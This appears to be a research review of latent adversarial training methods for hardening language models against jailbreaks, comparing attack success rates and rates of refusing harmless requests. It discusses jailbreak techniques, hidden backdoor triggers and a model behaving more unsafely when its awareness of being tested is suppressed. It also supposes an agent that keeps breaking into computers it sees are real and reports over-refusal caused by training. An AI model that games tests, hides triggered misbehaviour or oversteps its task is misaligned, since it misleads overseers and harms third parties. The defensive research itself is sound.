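Translating harmful requests may now be too easy a test. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent single harmful requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa to seven commercial models. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, an older version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests in Kiswahili. The two Kiswahili figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new test used only the 47 best machine translations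 from the original set of 314 requests, but the fall is far too large to be explained by this difference.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that the success of both attacks and defences varied by language. In languages with plenty of training data, models were safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A test of DAT would therefore need to combine translation with other attacks.

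### MixAT and persuasive rewordings

MixAT gives independent evidence on the value of natural prompts because its rewordings come from a different source. A language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and MixAT then perturbs the embeddings of the result. By default, half the training batches use reworded requests and half use plain ones, and both kinds are perturbed.

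Dékány and colleagues also trained on rewordings without perturbations. Their DualAT method trains on both kinds of example in separate batches. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B, in percent, based on 40 requests. The "any attack" column covers seven kinds of attempt.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
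| Perturbations only (CAT) | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewordings only | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on rewordings and training on perturbations again protect against different attacks, and combining them works much better than either alone. Perturbing the rewordings also seems better than keeping the two separate. Dékány and colleagues tested nine shares of rewordings from 10% to 90%, and MixAT, which perturbs the rewordings, had a lower worst-case rate than DualAT, which keeps the two separate, at eight of them.

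In the column for human-written jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 57.5% after training on persuasive rewordings and zero after CAT, which trains on embeddings that match no text. A simple division into natural and unnatural attacks doesn't explain this result. Natural prompts vary widely, and training on one kind doesn't necessarily help against another.

That may also be why MixAT did badly against inpainting. In the version Hu and colleagues tested, 45% of the training examples are persuasive rewordings, 45% are plain requests, and 10% are GCG attacks. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG, but with so few of those, a likelier explanation is that persuasive rewordings don't resemble the diffusion model's prompts. If so, DAT could fail in the same way against natural prompts that don't resemble its own. Hu and colleagues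 didn't test DAT against persuasive rewordings or human-written jailbreaks.

DAT might also gain from resampling its prompts during training. It chooses them in advance, although it renews the perturbations. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's attacks in advance on the original model, the worst-case attack success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

### WARDEN and the hardest training examples

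Another approach keeps the training prompts and gives more weight to those on which the model does worst. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, call their version WARDEN. It replaces the average of the adversarial losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ with

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

so that each example influences training in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. With losses of 1 and 3 and $\tau = 10$, the harder example gets 55% of the weight; with $\tau = 1$, it gets 88%. The most effective version recalculates $\tau$ at every step from the current losses.

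WARDEN helped most where the original method was weak. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO, a variant of CAT that trains on preferences between answers. For CAT itself, the average fell from 10.0% to about 5.7%. For MixAT on Llama-3-8B, it fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, or three fewer successes in 160 attempts.

These gains are little evidence of robustness to natural prompts. The four attacks were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, and did not include PAIR or prompts from a diffusion model. WARDEN is also mathematically limited in what it can do about Hu's approximation error, because it can only shift weight among examples already in the training set. If that set has no past-tense requests, reweighting can't add them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different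 attacks. Reweighting could be applied to DAT's sampled prompts, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Refusing harmless requests

After DAT, Llama-3-8B answered 46.4% of the XSTest requests, down from 66.0%. CAT caused the same fall, so the sampled prompts didn't lower the rate further on this model. They may have lowered it further on Qwen2.5-14B, where the rate fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT and to 46.4% with DAT.

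The true loss could be larger. Dékány and colleagues report that the original Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the XSTest requests, not 66%, though the two groups' figures for MixAT with GCG are close, at 47.6% and 45.6%. They must have run or scored the test differently. Depending on whose baseline is right, this kind of training lowers Llama's answer rate by about 20 or 50 percentage points. General-knowledge scores hardly changed, so checking only those scores would miss the problem.

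The embedding perturbations seem to cause most of the refusals of harmless requests. In Dékány's tests on Llama-3-8B, the model trained on rewordings alone answered 84.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 48.4% for CAT and 40.0% for MixAT. Hu's model trained only on sampled prompts also answered more harmless requests than DAT did. But single runs are unreliable here, since three runs of MixAT on Zephyr that differed only in random seed scored 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% on XSTest, with the same worst-case robustness. That spread suggests that a developer could train several versions and keep the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests.

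WARDEN has the same drawback on Xhonneux and colleagues' easier test of 40 harmless questions. On Zephyr, it halved the average attack success rate for CAPO, but the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN with CAT stopped every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless questions, while another answered them all but let 4.5% of attacks through.

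Better harmless examples might reduce over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to words and phrases that a model has learned to associate with harm, such as "inject" or "execute" in a question about databases. In its experiments with ordinary safety fine-tuning, about 22,000 general-purpose examples led to strong over-refusal, while 248 harmless examples containing such words and phrases led to much less and still improved safety. DAT and CAT both use general conversations to preserve helpfulness, so researchers could test the same change there.

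## Should attacks on hidden activations be made realistic?

Whether attacks should be realistic depends on which failures developers want to prevent. Limiting attacks to typical activations could waste less training and preserve more of a model's usefulness, and it suits failures that ordinary inputs cause. But it can miss a failure with a rare trigger, because the activations that produce that failure are unlike those of ordinary prompts. Few experiments test this choice directly, and some of the best recent results come from making attacks more varied without making them more realistic.

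### The Agent and the Surgeon

A model might behave badly only in situations that nobody can construct during training. Paul Christiano suggested in 2019 that an attacker could describe such a situation without producing the input itself. Evan Hubinger developed this into "relaxed adversarial training" later that year. His version weighs each description by how likely a matching input is to occur in use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on it.

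Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed letting the attacker (the "Surgeon") edit the activations of the model (the "Agent"). His example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. The Surgeon can trigger the misbehavior without solving the problem, because it only has to find the change that the solution would make to the activations.

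Jermyn wanted three limits on the Surgeon:

- **Distance from the output.** If the aim is a model that never writes "kill", an attacker who can edit the last layer will always win by pushing it towards that word.
- **Sparsity.** An attacker who can edit a whole layer can replace the model's entire state, so Jermyn suggested a cap of perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer.
- **Size.** Adding 5 to an activation may be reasonable, but adding a billion would break the model in uninformative ways.

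These limits keep the edited activations fairly close to the original ones so that the attack isn't trivially easy, but they don't require that a prompt be able to produce them. Jermyn expected developers to find the right settings by experiment, perhaps starting with tight limits and loosening them as the model improved.

Later work gives the first limit some support. He et al. found that, in language models used as classifiers, the neurons that mattered most to attacks were mainly in early and middle layers, and that defences placed late in the network were generally ineffective. SMAAT is an exception because it worked best on BERT's last layer.

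### A model that reacts to a factored number

A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* pointed out a problem with the size limit. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Say one neuron's activation is 0 on every ordinary prompt and 10 when the factors appear, and the model misbehaves when that activation is above 5.

If the attacker can change each neuron by at most 1, it can't change this one enough to trigger the failure directly. It would need many small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large one, and the commenter suspected that finding them could be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead. With an L2 limit of 6, for example, the attacker can change that one neuron by 6 and trigger the failure.

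Requiring typical activations would block the attack again. Clipping each neuron to its range in a batch of ordinary prompts would reset this one to 0. Scaling the perturbation to the natural variation of the activations would do the same:

$$\delta = \Sigma^{1/2}u, \qquad \|u\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of ordinary activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A neuron that never varies has only zeros in its row of the matrix, so the attack can't change its activation, however large $\epsilon$ is.

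The activation with the neuron at 10 is reachable, because a prompt containing the two primes would produce it, but it isn't typical. Let $T$ be the activations that ordinary prompts produce, $R$ those that any prompt can produce, and $B$ those within the attacker's size limit. For the loss $L$,

$$\max_{h \in T \cap B} L(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in R \cap B} L(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in B} L(h)$$

LAT can protect against prompts that nobody has tested because of the right-hand inequality. But hidden triggers are designed to be unusual, and a model that withstands only the attacks in $T$ may still fail on unusual prompts.

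Limiting the attack to reachable activations would avoid this problem in principle. But the obvious way to show that an activation is reachable is to find a prompt that produces it, which in this case would require factoring RSA-2048. LAT's main advantage is that it doesn't require finding such a prompt.

A trigger can also be missing from the training data but common once the model is in use. For example, a model might misbehave whenever a prompt mentions a date later than its training. Hubinger's weighting would give such a trigger a large weight if developers could estimate how often it will occur, but a constraint fitted to past prompts would exclude it.

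### What a constraint could save

The case for constraining attacks to realistic activations is that a model has limited capacity and training time. Learning to handle activations that no prompt produces uses up both and may damage abilities the model needs for real prompts.

LAT can worsen a model's performance on ordinary tasks. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that a LAT version of Llama 2 scored 13% on harmless requests and 7.7% on school mathematics problems, compared with 78% and 24.4% for the original. But these figures don't show that unrealistic activations caused the drops, because the model also trained on thousands of refusals, which could make it refuse too much whatever the attack looked like.

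Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment that scaled perturbations to natural variation is more relevant because it changed the shape of the attack. The loss of general knowledge disappeared, but so did most of the benefit for unlearning. Restricting attacks to a subspace of common variation may therefore preserve ability partly by making the attack less useful.

### Does steering produce unusual activations?

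Steering also edits activations, so it offers some evidence about what such edits do. Mishra and colleagues looked for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three small language models. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token.

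When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it normally would without steering. This is a problem for any definition of realism based on distance, because a steered activation can be closer to the original prompt's activation than to that of any other prompt the search tried, and still lead to a harmful answer where the original leads to a refusal. However, the search covered only prompts of the same length, so a longer prompt might have come closer.

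Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of harmful compliance before a request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones. A long prefix changes activations for many reasons, so this result is weak evidence about which states are reachable. But it does show that the same failure can arise from very different activations, so training on unreachable states may still protect against real prompts.

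A test of a LAT model supports this. When its reply was made to start with "Here", Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 92.8% of 572 requests, while its LAT version gave none. Steering the LAT version's activations still produced harmful answers 91.0% of the time. The researchers detected harmful answers by matching phrases, so the figures are rough, but the difference is large enough to show that a model can resist a prompt attack without resisting every edit to its activations.

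Other work suggests that the path of the edit matters. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along a curve fitted to its activations kept them much closer. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a steered model loses ability because its activations leave their manifold, so it isn't independent evidence for that explanation.

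Matching simple statistics is not enough to make an edit realistic. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rescaled random noise to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it was added to. Without this step, the output could degenerate into nonsense. For 96% of harmful requests, the rescaled noise made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer when added to at least one of the layers, though the most effective single layer worked for only 41%.

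Gu and colleagues call such shifts minor, but a vector with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation is also as long as the activation. Adding it doubles the mean and, if the two are uncorrelated, raises the standard deviation by about 41%, so the result no longer has the statistics that the rescaling was meant to preserve.

### A learned model of activations

A generative model can describe typical activations in more detail. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models as they read web text. To correct a steered activation $h$, they first mix it with random noise $\xi$:

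$$z = (1-t)\,h + t\,\xi, \qquad t = 0.5$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps, which pulls the activation towards its usual distribution while keeping much of its meaning. The same method works on unrealistic images.

The correction allowed stronger steering at the same level of fluency, including towards an "evil" persona. A model can therefore still behave badly after the correction makes its activations more typical, and an attack with this constraint would still find some failures. LAT could apply the correction after each step of its search.

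Such an attack would have three weaknesses. The diffusion model processes each token's activation separately, so it can't detect an impossible sequence of individually plausible activations. The attacker could also find strange activations that the diffusion model leaves unchanged. And since denoising moves activations towards those common in the training data, it would tend to return the factored-number neuron to 0.

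### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents an activation using a few active features from a large set. An attacker limited to a few features would satisfy a version of Jermyn's sparsity condition that applies to features instead of neurons.

The evidence so far comes from work on defence. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a method that finds which features change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then shifts them back while the model runs. The method preserved ability better than steering with the full activations in 11 of 12 comparisons. On Llama 3.1 it was about as safe as LAT and kept more ability, but on three other models LAT reached higher peak safety. Effective defence often required shifting tens to hundreds of features.

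Choosing meaningful features doesn't guarantee that the resulting activations are typical. If the features and strength are fixed, the method effectively adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the prompt. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Luo and colleagues replaced real activations in a Llama model with such reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.20, compared with 0.05 for activations passed through their diffusion model.

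### Removing a single refusal direction

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no LAT work using perturbations found by probing a model's representations. Later that year, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced such a method, ReFAT. They average a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and call the difference the refusal feature. Their attack removes it from an activation $h$:

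$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h + \bar{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the unit vector in the direction of the refusal feature, and $\bar{r}$ is the average component of harmless activations along it. The attack makes a harmful request's activations look harmless along $\hat{r}$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

Yu and colleagues justify this constraint with evidence from real jailbreaks. Four kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR, all shifted activations away from the refusal direction, and restoring the original value along it made the attacks largely ineffective. This is good reason to think the constraint captures something real prompts do. They also claim that removing the component along this direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but they compared it with 99 random directions, and a gradient search would be a much stronger comparison.

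The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B in percent. The last column is a conversation score out of 10.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal feature removed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 7.24 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 6.94 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 6.98 |

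ReFAT defended better than LAT against PAIR and worse against GCG, using roughly a tenth of the computation. Its large advantage in the fourth column is unsurprising, since it was trained on that attack. The comparison is also only approximate because, for LAT, Yu and colleagues used a model that Sheshadri's group had already trained on different data.

Yu and colleagues trained on a less realistic version of their attack, which was apparently good enough. The full attack includes a term, $\bar{r}$, that moves the activation to a value typical of harmless requests. Leaving this term out of the attack made the model perform much worse in early tests, but they left it out of training because including it took longer and brought little improvement.

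ReFAT's failures show the danger of estimating a constraint from a narrow sample. Some successful GCG prompts made the model answer in Italian or slang, while the refusal feature came from ordinary English instructions. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the feature from more varied requests.

### Starting from real or generated prompts

Running actual prompts through the model also produces realistic activations. DAT and MixAT do this with generated prompts and persuasive rewordings, though only the starting point of their attacks is realistic.

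*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares DAT with LAT, ReFAT and a new method on three models. It includes requests in other languages, which Hu's and Sheshadri's groups had not tested. The table shows average harmfulness scores for Llama-3-8B from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

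| Training | GCG | Other languages | Requests disguised in code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.7 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| DAT | 3.3 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

Targeted LAT more than halved the score for requests in other languages, and DAT's generated prompts added almost nothing. None of the three older methods helped much against requests disguised in code.

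### More varied attacks

Chen and colleagues think LAT fails on such requests because its attacks are too alike. Targeted LAT pushes towards a fixed harmful answer, and removing the refusal direction mostly leads to direct compliance. Their own attack has no target. It learns a set of directions to add at an early layer, and measures the average shift $c_k$ that each one causes at a later layer. It then maximizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of shifts:

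$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$$

This rewards shifts that are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a total of 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles.

This objective does not require activations to be typical, but some of the learned directions still made the model write code, play a role or answer in another language, much as real jailbreaks do. Unrealistic activations can therefore cause realistic kinds of failure, which may explain the better result on requests disguised in code.

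The evidence that variety is the cause is incomplete. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both beat a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than the number of directions, but to separate the two effects, they would also need to train on 64 similar directions. The gain in usefulness also varied by model. On Mistral-7B, the new method refused slightly more harmless requests than DAT or ReFAT.

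### A comparison with and without a constraint

An experiment on paraphrases comes close to a direct test. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, wanted models to answer equally well however a user words a question. Their attack looks for the largest perturbation $\delta$ that hardly changes the model's loss on the correct answer:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

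$J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the losses without and with the perturbation. The constraint is supposed to preserve the question's meaning, so that the perturbation acts like a paraphrase.

A judge compared Llama-3-8B's answers with GPT-4's on 100 questions, each with ten paraphrases. For the worst paraphrase of each question, the judge preferred Llama-3-8B's answer 4.98% of the time with the constraint and 1.56% without it. Averaged over all paraphrases, the rates were 17.9% with the constraint and 16.7% without it.

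This is weaker evidence for a constraint than it seems. Without one, the attack makes the perturbation as large as possible, so it is a poor substitute for ordinary LAT, which has a size limit. In the main comparison on the same model, ordinary LAT scored 2.04% on the worst paraphrases and the constrained method scored 1.99%. The constrained method's own score thus varied between experiments by nearly as much as the supposed benefit. The constrained method did preserve ability better, averaging 60.4% on six general tests against 57.0% for LAT, mostly because LAT did badly on one of them.

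The constraint also applies to the model's answer rather than its activations, so a perturbation could satisfy it and still leave the activations far from typical. A cleaner experiment would train the same model on the same data with equally strong attacks, varying only whether the activations had to be typical. It would test both a trojan with a rare trigger and failures on ordinary prompts, since a constraint could help with one and hurt with the other.

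### Changing the training content instead

Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), the questionnaire method mentioned earlier, keeps the usual latent attack and changes what the model learns. It trains on 66 personality statements, such as "I insult people", and no harmful requests.

Le and colleagues' method reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 27% to zero and PAIR's from 25% to 3%. The model's mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 73.7%, compared with 45.8% after LAT. On Llama 2, their method lowered GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%, while LAT lowered it to zero.

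The Llama 3 result weakens the argument that unrealistic activations cause the damage to a model. LPA doesn't require its attacks to be realistic either, yet it preserved most of the model's ability. The content and length of training may matter more.

LPA can still make a model too cautious. Le and colleagues report that a model trained with LPA refused 97.3% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, hardly better than the 99.6% refused with LAT. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Qwen3-8B refused 66% after training with a later version of LPA, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% after LAT.

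The later version also tested statements with reversed, shuffled or irrelevant content. These eventually lowered the success of direct harmful requests too, but severely damaged general ability. Part of LPA's effect may therefore come from training under perturbation, regardless of the statements' content, and the choice of statements may determine how much general ability the model keeps.

### Jailbreak tests and failures in use

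Jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and trojan tests measure whether a planted trigger causes a known kind of bad answer. Failures in deployment can be quite different. Suppose a developer asks a model to break into a simulated network as a security test, but a configuration error has connected the test to the internet. The model encounters signs that the systems are real but still breaks into a company's computers.

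Real inputs would cause this failure, so the activations behind it would be reachable. They might even be typical of long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions by itself, though not of the chat messages and web text from which researchers usually estimate what is typical. A realism constraint for agents would therefore need to be based on activations from agent tasks.

The attack would also need a different target, because the mistake in this example is continuing a permitted task when the model should stop. An attack that pushes the model towards "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" doesn't search for that mistake, and teaching the model to refuse all security work would be a poor remedy. None of the LAT experiments described above tested a model on agent tasks of this kind.

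One possible attack, similar to ReFAT, would suppress the model's internal representation of the evidence that a system is real, and training would teach the model to stop and check anyway. A related experiment suggests that such edits can expose hidden problems. According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic found almost no unsafe responses from Claude 4.5 in standard tests, but unsafe behaviour increased, to 8% in one trial, when steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It may be that no prompt produces the steered state, so developers would still have to check on unaltered agent tasks whether training against it prevents real failures.
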